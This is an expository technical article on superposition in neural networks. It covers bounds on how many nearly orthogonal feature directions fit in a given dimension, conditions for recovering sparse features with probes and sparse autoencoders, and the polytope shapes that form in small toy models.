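# Nearly orthogonal feature directions and the conditions for recovering sparse features

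## Features as directions, and two questions about them

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers, one list per layer. Each number is the activation of a single unit, or neuron, and the full list for a layer of d neurons is an activation vector, a point in d-dimensional space. In large language models, d is in the thousands. To learn what a model has computed about a text, researchers must interpret these vectors, and looking at one neuron at a time mostly fails. Some neurons match a recognisable property of the input, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) observed that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties.

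A common proposal is that properties correspond to directions in a network's activation space, whether or not those directions line up with neurons, and that the network stores more properties than the space has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be orthogonal, but they can be nearly orthogonal, and much research on interpreting networks relies on the hope that this is enough.

### The linear model

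A feature is a property of the input, for example that a text is a question or that it is about dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat a feature as any function that assigns a number to each text, so that features exist whether or not a model represents them. Elhage and colleagues found a satisfactory definition hard to come by and offered three working ones. The mathematics can go ahead without a verdict. Suppose there are n features, and let x_i be the strength of feature i on the present input, with zero for absent. The linear representation hypothesis gives each feature a fixed vector w_i, its feature direction, and makes the activation vector h a weighted sum:

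h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n, or h = Wx for short.

The columns of the d × n matrix W, called the dictionary, are the feature directions, which normally have length one. Only the step from x to h has to be linear, so the features can be complicated functions of the text.

The model also requires the entries of x to be non-negative, since a text cannot contain a negative amount of a concept, and nearly all of them to be zero. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which concerns tennis, two named players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive win, but is unrelated to almost every other concept. In the case of interest, the number k of features active on one input is much smaller than d, and d is much smaller than n.

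How well this model fits real networks is an empirical question. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, added an image-recognition network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and found that the sum closely matched its vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the match was clearly better than a baseline set by how similar the separate pictures already were, while adding raw pixels gave no such result. Ten examples with two objects each are weak evidence for a claim about many thousands of features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review findings that language models arrange days and months around a circle, which takes two dimensions and so doesn't fit a model in which each feature is one direction with a strength. Reading the circle as a two-dimensional feature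 is contested, because correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer can also produce a circle.

### Overlap, interference and sparsity

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions agree. For vectors of length one, it equals their inner product. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The Gram matrix, WᵀW, is the n × n table of all these inner products, with ones down the diagonal.

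The table matters because of what happens when someone tries to read a feature. The simplest way to read feature i is to take the inner product of h with w_i, which gives

⟨w_i, h⟩ = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} x_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩.

The first term is the value we want. The sum is interference, the contribution of other active features to the reading. It can raise or lower the reading, depending on the signs of the overlaps.

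If n is no larger than d, the directions can all be perpendicular, in which case the Gram matrix WᵀW is the identity and there is no interference. If n exceeds d, this is impossible, because WᵀW has rank at most d and the n × n identity has rank n. At best, the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are then all small.

The superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues state it, is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by using almost-orthogonal directions, which causes some interference. Sparsity makes this trade worthwhile. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features in a single dimension, with directions +1 and −1. A positive h indicates the first feature and a negative h the second. The scheme fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each is present on one input in a hundred, independently, that happens on one input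 in ten thousand. Representing only one of the features would cause an error on one input in a hundred.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose two features each have their own neuron, and we rotate both feature directions together by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other.

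### Three colours in a plane

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. A colour consists of amounts of red, green and blue, written (r, g, b), each between 0 and 1, with smaller numbers darker. The colour is stored in only two dimensions, so n = 3 and d = 2. Red has the direction (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). The three directions are 120 degrees apart, and every off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is −1/2.

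A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), lands at the point (1/3, 0). A medium salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), lands at the same point, because the first coordinate is 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the green and blue contributions to the second coordinate cancel.

This happens because the three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours changes nothing. Salmon is dark red plus 2/3 of each colour, so the two share a point. Elhage and colleagues describe the same triangle as what remains of three-dimensional space after projecting out the direction (1, 1, 1). White, which is (1, 1, 1), lands on the origin together with black, and no decoding method can separate them.

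Now suppose that at most two colours can be active. The colours that share a point differ only by a common amount of red, green and blue, and exactly one of them has no negative entry and at least one zero. Subtracting the smallest of the three amounts from all of them gives that colour. The point (1/3, 0) therefore now represents only dark red. This limit removes salmon and white from the palette.

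The limit of two colours removes the ambiguity only because negative amounts are also banned. If they were allowed, subtracting 1/3 from every entry of dark red would give (0, −1/3, −1/3), which has only two active entries and still lands at (1/3, 0).

### Packing is one question, recovery another

The packing question is whether n directions fit into d dimensions with little overlap, and it concerns only W. The recovery question is whether the vector h determines the features x, and the answer also depends on which x can occur. In the colour example, the three arrows are spread as widely as possible in a plane. With the same three arrows, recovery succeeded with two active colours and failed with three.

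Small overlaps can also add up, so a bound on the overlap between each pair of directions doesn't determine the total interference. Suppose every pair overlaps by 0.05 in absolute value, and twenty other features are active at strength 1. If all the overlaps have the same sign, the total interference is 1.0, as large as the signal from a fully active feature. If the signs are random, it is typically about 0.22.

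Features can sometimes be read accurately even when their directions overlap heavily. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are far from perpendicular. They read "cat" with a separate probe vector perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and "happy" with one perpendicular to the "cat" direction. Both readings are exact. A linear reading requires a small overlap between each probe and the *other* features' directions, but the directions themselves can overlap heavily.

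### Three recovery tasks

Recovery can mean finding the active features when the directions are known, finding them in a single linear step, or learning the directions themselves. Each may be possible when the next is not, as the example of the three colours shows.

Two-colour mixtures are easy to recover if the directions are known and any computation is allowed. For example, the orange (1, 0.4, 0) has inner products of 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7 with the red, green and blue directions. Subtracting the smallest from each gives 1.5, 0.6 and 0, and multiplying these by 2/3 gives the original amounts exactly. The general problem belongs to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from fewer measurements than unknowns.

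Comparing the readings with each other recovered the orange, but a one-step linear reading makes no such comparison. It uses one fixed probe vector and one inner product for each feature, followed at most by a cut-off such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Shi and colleagues show that this works perfectly on the triangle when a single feature is active. On the orange, it gives 0.8, 0 and 0, so it misses the green. Better probes cannot fix this, because two-colour mixtures containing red fill a 240-degree sector of the plane, while a linear test with a cut-off is positive only on one side of a straight line.

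The restriction to one step is still natural, because a neuron in the next layer computes an inner product and applies a cut-off. Garg and colleagues therefore distinguish linear representation (h = Wx) from linear accessibility (probes can read x from h), and they prove that linear accessibility generally needs more dimensions. For a million features with 100 active, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and about 20,000 for linear recovery. These figures are only a rough indication, because they come from growth formulas with the unknown constants set to one, and at these sizes the theorem behind the larger figure covers only errors too big to be of interest.

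Both tasks so far take W as given, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic for a trained network, where researchers see only activation vectors. In the colour example, someone who saw only the points that two-colour mixtures produce would see a filled regular hexagon. If the three arrows are reversed to stand for cyan, magenta and yellow, every point of the hexagon is again a mixture of at most two colours, in amounts between 0 and 1. Both dictionaries fit every point exactly, and someone who knows either one can decode every point without ambiguity. Only the frequencies of the points can settle which dictionary is right. If pure red, green and blue turn up often, that favours the first dictionary, because it describes each of them with one active feature and the second needs two.

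A sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for this third task. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activation vectors, and it has two parts:

z = ReLU(Uh + b), and ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder turns h into a long list z, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the columns of D. Training rewards a close reconstruction and a z with few active entries. If training succeeds, the columns of D are the feature directions and the entries of z are the feature strengths, up to order and scale. Someone chooses the number of columns before training, so it isn't evidence of how many features the model has. The design also combines two of the tasks, since it has to learn the directions with an encoder limited to a single linear step and a cut-off.

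Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested it on a problem the same size as the colour example (three features, two dimensions and two features active) and left one of the three feature pairs out of the training data. The sparse autoencoder failed to recover the features. Sparse coding, which solves a fresh optimisation problem for every input, recovered them up to scale. They then separated the tasks on synthetic data with up to 10,000 features. Given the true dictionary, an iterative solver kept a recovery score of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect. When the same kind of solver also had to learn the dictionary, its score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. In a smaller test with 100 features, about a thousand training examples were enough to raise the score from 0.5 to 0.98, so a shortage of data may explain part of the failure at 10,000 features.

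No such score can be computed for a real language model, because nobody has its true dictionary. Researchers can instead check indirectly whether separately trained autoencoders learn the same features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that autoencoders differing only in their random starting point learn different features. In their experiments on two large text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with about 4,000 columns had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 columns. We would expect such matches if the autoencoders had found real directions, but a shared bias would also produce them.

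## How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

The number of directions that fit in d dimensions depends on how much overlap we accept. A set of unit vectors is ε-almost orthogonal if the inner product of every pair lies between −ε and ε. A tolerance of ε = 0.1 allows angles from about 84 to 96 degrees, and ε = 0.01 allows angles from about 89.4 to 90.6 degrees. The coherence of a dictionary, μ, is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns, so it is the smallest ε for which the columns are ε-almost orthogonal.

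The number of directions that fit in d dimensions is d if the tolerance is zero, but it grows exponentially with d for any fixed tolerance above zero. This growth is the usual reason for thinking that networks have plenty of room for features, though it may not start until d is very large. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists the widths of common language models, and three of them make good test cases: d = 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 12,288 for GPT-3.

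### Random directions

The usual proof uses random directions. Each vector has d coordinates, each set to +1/√d or −1/√d by a fair coin toss, so its length is exactly 1. The inner product of two such vectors is (Z_1 + … + Z_d)/d, where each Z is a product of two random signs and so is itself a fair random sign. This average has mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the inner product is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.036 for d = 768.

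A much larger overlap needs the signs to agree far more often than chance. The blog post *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product* bounds the probability in a few lines. For any λ > 0, Markov's inequality gives

P(Z_1 + … + Z_d > dε) ≤ E[exp(λ(Z_1 + … + Z_d))] / exp(λdε) = (cosh λ)^d · exp(−λdε).

Since cosh λ ≤ exp(λ²/2), the right-hand side is at most exp(d(λ²/2 − λε)). Setting λ = ε minimizes this bound, giving exp(−dε²/2). An overlap below −ε is just as unlikely, so the overlap of a given pair exceeds the tolerance ε in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/2).

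Now draw n vectors. They form n(n−1)/2 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair fails is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is less than n²·exp(−dε²/2). As long as

n ≤ exp(dε²/4),

this is at most 1, so some draw has no bad pair and a suitable set exists.

At a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 directions for d = 4,096 and about 2 × 10¹³ for d = 12,288, the width of GPT-3. For d = 768 it gives about 7, while an orthonormal basis has 768 directions with no overlap, so the formula is correct but useless at this width. It gives more directions than the basis only above about 3,230 dimensions. At a tolerance of 0.01, that threshold rises to more than half a million dimensions, and the formula gives fewer than two directions at GPT-3's width.

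The Princeton lecture notes *High Dimensional Geometry, Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction* give the number of unit vectors that can have all their angles between 88 and 92 degrees as 2 in the plane, 3 in ordinary space and exp(cd) in d dimensions, for some constant c > 0. The argument above gives a c of about 0.0003, which is so small that exp(cd) doesn't exceed d until d is about 34,000.

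The guarantee is weak partly because the proof requires a draw with no bad pairs. A better method is to draw more vectors and discard one from each bad pair. If we draw ½exp(dε²/2) vectors, we expect fewer than half as many bad pairs as vectors, so at least ¼exp(dε²/2) vectors can remain. This doubles the exponent. The guarantee rises to 2 × 10⁸ directions for d = 4,096 and 10²⁶ for d = 12,288. For d = 768 it rises only to 12, or to about 90 if we replace the tail bound of 4.3% per pair with the true probability of about 0.55%.

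### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Writers on superposition often cite a different result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, for the exponential claim. The blog post quotes a sentence from Anthropic's interpretability work that states that exp(n) almost-orthogonal vectors fit into n dimensions and refers to the lemma. According to the post, the lemma doesn't obviously imply this.

The lemma is about compressing a given set of points. For any N points and any distortion δ between 0 and 1, if d > 8·ln N/δ², there is a linear map into d dimensions that multiplies every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. The bound on d doesn't depend on the original dimension. Luisto gives the example of 10,000 images of a million pixels each, which fit into about 7,000 dimensions at a distortion of 0.1. Ten million images fit into only about 13,000.

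The lemma gives nearly orthogonal directions when it is applied to N perpendicular unit vectors in N dimensions, together with the origin. Compression approximately preserves the distances to the origin, so the vectors' lengths stay close to one. The distances between vectors stay close to √2, and the lengths and distances together constrain the angles. Luisto shows that the absolute cosine similarity after compression is at most 2δ/(1 − δ). The lemma therefore implies the exponential claim, and only the size of the numbers remains to be determined.

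They are very small. For d = 768 and a tolerance of 1/3, Luisto gets 13 directions, and even that is too many. The calculation takes δ = 1/6, which guarantees a tolerance of only 0.4. A tolerance of ε requires δ = ε/(2 + ε), here 1/7, and the lemma then guarantees six directions. In general it guarantees any number N below

exp((d/8)·(ε/(2 + ε))²) − 1.

The survey prints the squared term as (2ε/(1 − ε))², which can't be right because it doesn't reproduce the survey's own figures. In those figures, at a tolerance of 0.1, the lemma gives more directions than an orthonormal basis only from 29,748 dimensions, and over a million directions at 40,000 dimensions. These figures follow from (ε/(2 − ε))², which has a sign error. With the corrected term, (ε/(2 + ε))², the lemma gives more directions than an orthonormal basis only from about 37,000 dimensions, and about 84,000 directions at 40,000 dimensions.

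For small ε, the lemma's exponent is about dε²/32, an eighth of what the direct random construction gives. The lemma gives a weaker bound because it covers every possible set of points, while we need only one set of perpendicular ones.

### Better arrangements at small widths

Because the theory helps so little at d = 768, Luisto generated sets of directions by computer in three ways. The first method drew random unit vectors. The second took a random orthonormal basis of a higher-dimensional space and kept the first d coordinates of each vector. Both drew twice as many vectors as needed and pruned half. The third started from random vectors, added the opposite of each, and moved all these points to reduce the sum of 1/distance^p over all pairs, as if they repelled one another. Using exponents p up to about 16 sped this up. Directly minimizing the largest overlaps worked poorly.

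In 768 dimensions, the best sets had a largest overlap of 0.025 for 800 directions, 0.047 for 2,000 and 0.082 for 8,000. An unpruned random set of 8,000 would have a largest overlap of about 0.2. So at a tolerance of 0.1, at least 8,000 directions fit, which is more than ten times the number of dimensions, although the random construction guarantees only 7 directions.

Arrangements made by hand have lower coherence than the simulations, which counts against Luisto's suggestion that similar results from different methods would be weak evidence that a mathematical limit is near. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all perpendicular, and there is one of order 768. Dividing its rows by √768 gives unit vectors that overlap with each vector of the standard basis by exactly 1/√768, or about 0.036. Together, these rows and the standard basis make 1,536 directions with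 a coherence of 0.036, while the best simulation with 1,500 directions reached 0.041.

A construction from Reed–Solomon codes, which the blog post mentions, fits many more directions. It uses a finite field with q elements, a number system in which all four arithmetic operations work, which exists whenever q is a power of a prime. The vectors have q² coordinates, labeled by the pairs (x, y) of field elements. Each polynomial f of degree at most r gives a vector of length one, with 1/√q at the q positions (x, f(x)) and zeros elsewhere. There are q^(r+1) such polynomials. Any two of them agree at no more than r values of x, so the inner product of their vectors is at most r/q.

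With q = 27 and r = 2, this gives 19,683 directions in 729 dimensions, and no overlap exceeds 2/27, or about 0.074. The directions fit into 768 dimensions with 39 to spare. This set has more than twice as many directions as Luisto's largest set, and its coherence is lower. With q = 64 and r = 6, it gives over four trillion directions in 4,096 dimensions.

| Directions at a tolerance of 0.1 | d = 768 | d = 4,096 | d = 12,288 |
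|---|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal basis | 768 | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Random, no bad pairs | 7 | 28,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Random, bad pairs discarded | 12 | 2 × 10⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Polynomials over a finite field | 19,683 | 4 × 10¹² | 3 × 10²² |

The random method gives more directions than the polynomial construction only at the largest width. At a fixed tolerance, the number of directions from the polynomial construction grows more slowly than exponentially with width, but it starts out much higher.

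### The Welch bound

All the counts so far are lower limits, since each comes from a set of directions that exists. An upper limit has to hold for every possible set, and we can find one by comparing areas. We draw a circular cap on the sphere around each direction and its opposite, with a radius of half the smallest allowed angle. If every pair of directions meets the tolerance, no two caps overlap, so their total area can't exceed the sphere's, which limits the number of directions.

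For d = 768, Luisto computes area limits of about 10¹³⁴ directions at a tolerance of 0.1 and 10¹¹⁸ at 0.01. At a tolerance of zero, the area limit is still about 10¹¹⁶, although only 768 directions fit. The limit is this loose because round caps leave nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere uncovered.

Rank is a much better guide. Since the Gram matrix has rank at most d, it has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, and these add up to n, the sum of the ones on the diagonal. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of d numbers that add up to n must total at least n²/d. For a symmetric matrix, the sum of the squared eigenvalues is also the sum of all the squared entries, which here is n from the diagonal plus the squared overlaps. So

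Σ_{i≠j} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩² ≥ n²/d − n.

Dividing by the n(n−1) off-diagonal entries shows that the mean squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest overlap can't be smaller than the root of the mean square, and this gives the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

For the three colour directions in a plane, the bound is √(1/4) = 1/2, which is exactly their overlap. For 8,000 directions in 768 dimensions, the bound is 0.034, compared with 0.082 in the best simulation.

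Solving for n turns the bound into a limit on the number of directions. If μ is below 1/√d, then

n ≤ d(1 − μ²)/(1 − dμ²).

At a tolerance of 0.01, this allows at most 831 directions in 768 dimensions, compared with the area argument's limit of 10¹¹⁸. In 4,096 dimensions, it allows at most 6,936. A network that needed overlaps as small as 0.01 would gain very little from superposition at these widths.

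### Tight and equiangular tight frames

The derivation used two inequalities, and the conditions for equality in them give two standard definitions. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is an equality when all d non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Then WWᵀ = A·I, and the directions form a tight frame. For unit vectors, A = n/d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that with a tight frame, taking the inner product of h with every direction, multiplying each direction by its result, adding up and dividing by A returns h exactly. This recovers the activation vector, which we already had, but not the feature strengths x.

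A tight frame can still contain vectors with large overlaps. For example, listing the vectors of an orthonormal basis twice gives a tight frame with n = 2d and WWᵀ = 2I, but its coherence is 1 because each vector has an identical copy.

The other step, from the mean square to the maximum, is exact when all overlaps have the same absolute value. A unit-length tight frame with this property is called an equiangular tight frame, and only these frames meet the Welch bound exactly. The colour triangle is one, with A = 3/2. Any d + 1 directions pointing to the corners of a regular simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron, also form one, and every overlap is −1/d. Fitting one extra direction into 768 dimensions therefore requires overlaps of only 0.0013 in absolute value.

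Such arrangements can have at most d(d+1)/2 directions in d dimensions. Gerzon proved this by replacing each direction w_i with the matrix w_i·w_iᵀ. The inner product of two of these matrices is the square of the original overlap, so for an equiangular set it is 1 for a matrix with itself and μ² for any other pair. Matrices with these inner products are linearly independent if μ is below 1, and the space of symmetric d × d matrices has d(d+1)/2 dimensions, so it can't hold more of them than that. The limit is 3 in the plane, which the triangle achieves, and 295,296 in 768 dimensions. Beyond this number, every arrangement has a coherence strictly above the Welch bound.

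The bound can also be unattainable when n is only slightly larger than d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues recall that an equiangular tight frame of n vectors in d dimensions exists only if one also exists with n vectors in n − d dimensions. Gerzon's limit applies to this second frame too. In 768 dimensions, it rules out equiangular tight frames with 2 to 39 more vectors than dimensions, including Luisto's smallest case of 800 vectors. *Nearly orthogonal vectors and small antipodal spherical codes* (Bukh and Cox, 2018) finds that the best arrangement of d + k vectors depends on whether k(k+1)/2 equiangular lines exist in k dimensions.

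In high dimensions, far fewer directions fit if every pair must have the same fixed overlap. In *Equiangular lines with a fixed angle*, Zhao (2019) announced a proof, with four co-authors, that determines the maximum number of lines for every fixed angle when the dimension d is large. This maximum grows only in proportion to d. If the overlaps may take any value up to the one set by that angle, the maximum grows exponentially with d.

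### Limits at larger tolerances

Once the tolerance reaches 1/√d, the Welch bound no longer limits n. Alon, in *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank*, extends its reach with a neat trick. Raise every entry of the Gram matrix to the power k. The ones on the diagonal stay as they are, while the off-diagonal entries shrink from at most ε to at most ε^k. The rank goes up, but only to R = C(d + k − 1, k), the number of ways to choose k items from d kinds with repetition. The eigenvalue argument now applies to the new matrix and gives

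n ≤ R(1 − ε^(2k))/(1 − Rε^(2k)), whenever Rε^(2k) < 1.

For d = 768 and ε = 0.1, k = 19 gives the lowest limit, about 2 × 10³⁸. This is far below the previous limit of 10¹³⁴, but still far above the 19,683 directions we can construct.

Alon's theorem puts the trick into a general form. For tolerances between 1/√n and 1/2, the dimension must satisfy

d ≥ c·ln n/(ε²·log(1/ε))

for some positive constant c that the proof leaves unspecified. The random construction shows that 4·ln n/ε² dimensions are enough. The two differ by a constant and a factor of log(1/ε), so for large problems we know fairly well how the required dimension grows. Actual sizes are less certain. Suppose we want a billion directions at a tolerance of 0.1. The power trick with k = 4 shows that at least 215 dimensions are necessary. The polynomial construction with q = 53 and r = 5 shows that 2,809 are enough.

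Kabatiansky and Levenshtein proved a sharper limit in 1978 for points on a sphere when d is very large. At small tolerances, ln n can be at most about (dε²/4)·ln(4e/ε²). For ε = 0.1 this is 0.0175d, while random drawing with discards achieves 0.005d. The bound has an error term that becomes negligible only as d grows, so it gives no firm number for d = 768. Luisto mentions this bound but leaves it for future work.

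### How the count depends on the tolerance

Whether the number of directions grows linearly, polynomially or exponentially with d depends on how the tolerance ε compares with 1/√d, the typical overlap of two random directions. Below 1/√d, the Welch bound keeps the growth close to linear. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, note that there are always fewer than 2d directions when ε is at most 1/√(2d). For d = 768, this threshold is about 0.0255.

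When the tolerance ε is a small multiple of 1/√d, the number of directions that fit is a power of d. For d = q², the polynomial construction gives d^((r+1)/2) directions with overlaps of at most r/√d, so doubling the tolerance from 1/√d to 2/√d raises its count from d to d^1.5. Chawin and Haviv derive an upper limit of 2^(c·d·ε²·log(1/ε)) from Alon's theorem. This limit is also a power of d in this range, but the exponent depends on another unspecified constant.

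The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d only if the tolerance stays fixed. A tolerance of 0.1 is 2.8 times 1/√d for d = 768, 6.4 times for d = 4,096 and 11 times for d = 12,288, so it is fairly strict for GPT-2 and loose for GPT-3. The claim that exponentially many directions fit therefore fails at GPT-2's width and understates how many fit at GPT-3's.

### Largest overlap and typical overlap

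Coherence measures only the largest overlap between any two directions. The derivation of the Welch bound also gives a lower bound on the mean squared overlap, and random directions come close to it. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap is at least 0.0352 in any arrangement and about 0.0361 for random directions, so careful placement can reduce it very little.

If k other features are active at strength 1, and the signs of their overlaps are balanced, the interference is typically about √(k/d). This does not depend on n, the total number of features. With 100 other features active in 4,096 dimensions, the interference is about 0.16.

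Overlaps between directions need balanced signs to keep interference small when many features are active. The polynomial construction in 4,096 dimensions has a coherence of 0.094, much less than the 0.16 or so that the same number of random directions would have. But none of its overlaps is negative, and their average is 1/64, so a hundred active features would produce interference of about 1.6. That is more than the signal and ten times as much as random directions would produce. Giving each non-zero entry a random sign fixes this. The largest possible overlap stays at 0.094, and the typical interference falls to that of random directions.

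Only a few directions can all have strongly negative overlaps with one another. If every inner product is at most −ε, then the squared length of the sum of n unit vectors is at most n − n(n−1)ε. A squared length can't be negative, so n is at most 1 + 1/ε, in any number of dimensions. The colour triangle reaches this limit, with three vectors and every inner product at −1/2.

A low average doesn't guarantee a low maximum either. Luisto describes a popular video in which a computer search minimised the average overlap but left a few pairs overlapping badly. The survey also measures the vectors that real models assign to their vocabulary. In the smallest GPT-2, pairs of these vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.27, so their root-mean-square overlap is more than seven times that of random directions. Under the linear model, though, each vocabulary vector is a sum of several features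 rather than a single feature direction, so the vectors of words that share features should overlap.

### Room for a billion concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, estimate how much overlap a realistic number of concepts would require. Their benchmark tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activation vectors with known feature directions, so they had to decide how closely to pack those directions. They measure overlap by taking each direction's largest absolute overlap with any other and averaging these values over all directions. The result lies between the typical overlap and the coherence.

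For random directions, this average has an exact formula. The squared cosine similarity of two random unit vectors follows a Beta(1/2, (d−1)/2) distribution. If we fix one direction, its overlaps with the other n − 1 are independent, so the probability that all of them are below a given value is the probability for one overlap, raised to the power n − 1. The resulting average is close to √(2·ln n/d). The formula printed in the paper, √(ln n/d), omits the factor of 2. For the benchmark's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the printed formula gives 0.11, while the exact calculation gives the 0.15 that the paper reports.

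For a billion random directions in 2,048 dimensions, roughly the width of Google's Gemma-2-2b model, the largest cosine similarity between one direction and any other is typically about 0.14. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the features in their benchmark overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model of that size. Width affects this estimate far more than the number of features does. Going from ten million features to a billion raises it by only about 13%, and with 6,000 dimensions it stays below 0.1 even for ten trillion directions.

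These figures hold for random directions, and deliberate placement can achieve smaller overlaps at the widths of real networks. With 19,683 directions in 768 dimensions, more than the benchmark has, the polynomial arrangement keeps every overlap at or below 0.074, half the benchmark's average of 0.15. For q = 43 and r = 5, it places 6.3 billion directions in 1,849 dimensions with no overlap above 0.12, while a billion random directions in 2,048 dimensions would include a pair that overlaps by about 0.19. The paper's claim that sphere-packing bounds prove the best possible placement is essentially no better than random at these widths is therefore wrong. The area bound at d = 768 is so loose that it would permit 10¹¹⁶ perfectly orthogonal directions, and the sharper bounds still leave a wide gap.

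## The polytopes that small trained models form

Training arranges a network's feature directions to lower a loss, not to keep their largest overlap small. Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could inspect every direction, and found that the directions formed regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Later papers have partly proved why these shapes form, but larger or differently trained models don't form them.

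### The 2022 toy model

The inputs were synthetic lists of n feature strengths. Each strength was zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the rest. We write p = 1 − S for the probability that a feature is active. The network compressed the list to d numbers, h = Wx, and rebuilt it with the same matrix:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature's own direction is therefore also the probe that reads it, and the Gram matrix WᵀW and the bias b together fix everything the network does. Training minimized the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

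L = Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)², averaged over inputs.

The first sweep varied the sparsity of 20 features compressed into 5 dimensions, with the importance of feature i falling as 0.7^i. A network without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the others. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always active. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in antipodal pairs (two exactly opposite directions), starting with the less important features. At high sparsity, every feature shared its dimensions with others. A sweep with 80 features in 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

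A small network was trained to represent five features of unequal importance in a plane. When all the features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

### What each overlap costs

For the network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks and found that the loss behaves like

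Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖w_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent features, and the second is the loss from interference. With equal importances, they add up to the sum of the squared entries of I − WᵀW. No matrix of rank d can bring this total below n − d, and a network can reach n − d by dropping n − d features, so superposition can't reduce the loss any further here.

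The ReLU changes the second sum. The loss splits according to how many features are active:

L = Sⁿ L_0 + p Sⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p² Sⁿ⁻² L_2 + …

When features are rare, L_0 and L_1 dominate. L_0 only penalizes positive biases. L_1 covers inputs with a single active feature, and for a feature at full strength it is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖w_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(⟨w_i, w_j⟩ + b_j)².

With the ReLU, a negative overlap adds no error, because the negative output it produces is set to zero. A positive overlap still adds its square to the loss, but a negative bias can cancel a small one. The bias also lowers the outputs for active features, and the network can compensate by lengthening their directions. With a bias of −β and a squared length of 1 + β, a fully active feature is recovered exactly, while weaker ones still come out too low.

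This explains the pentagon. Suppose five equally important features share a plane, and only one is active at a time. Two antipodal pairs can represent four of them, but dropping the fifth adds a loss of 1/3, averaged over its strengths. In a pentagon of unit vectors, each direction overlaps its two neighbours by 0.31 and the two opposite directions by −0.81. Only the overlaps with neighbours add loss, for a total of 0.32 across the five features, barely less than dropping one. A bias of −0.2 and squared lengths of 1.2 reduce the pentagon's loss to 0.09, well below the loss from the antipodal pairs.

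Once two features are often active together, negative overlaps stop being free. The earlier example of two features in one dimension shows where sharing stops paying. If both are active, the pair (+1, −1) misreads each by the smaller of the two strengths, whose mean square is 1/6. Let the features have importances 1 and I, with I at most 1. The pair then costs (1 + I)p²/6. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its average costs I(p/3 − p²/4). The pair is better when

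p < 4I/(2 + 5I).

Two equally important features should therefore share a dimension when each is active less than 57% of the time. If one is a tenth as important as the other, they should share a dimension only when each is active less than 16% of the time.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks over a grid of importances and sparsities for this case and found similarly sharp borders. They call the change a first-order phase change because the best solution switches abruptly where two loss curves cross. Their comparison omits a solution in which both features have weights near 1/√2 and the network outputs a blend of the two. Shi and colleagues point to an exact calculation by Tom McGrath showing that this can happen in the version without a bias when both features are important and frequent.

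### How much of a dimension a feature gets

To study the shapes in larger networks, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and put 400 of them into 30 dimensions. They first measured the number of dimensions per stored feature. As sparsity rose, this ratio fell, but it stayed at 1/2 over a wide range. They then defined a measure for single features, the feature dimensionality:

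D_i = ‖w_i‖⁴ / Σ_j ⟨w_i, w_j⟩².

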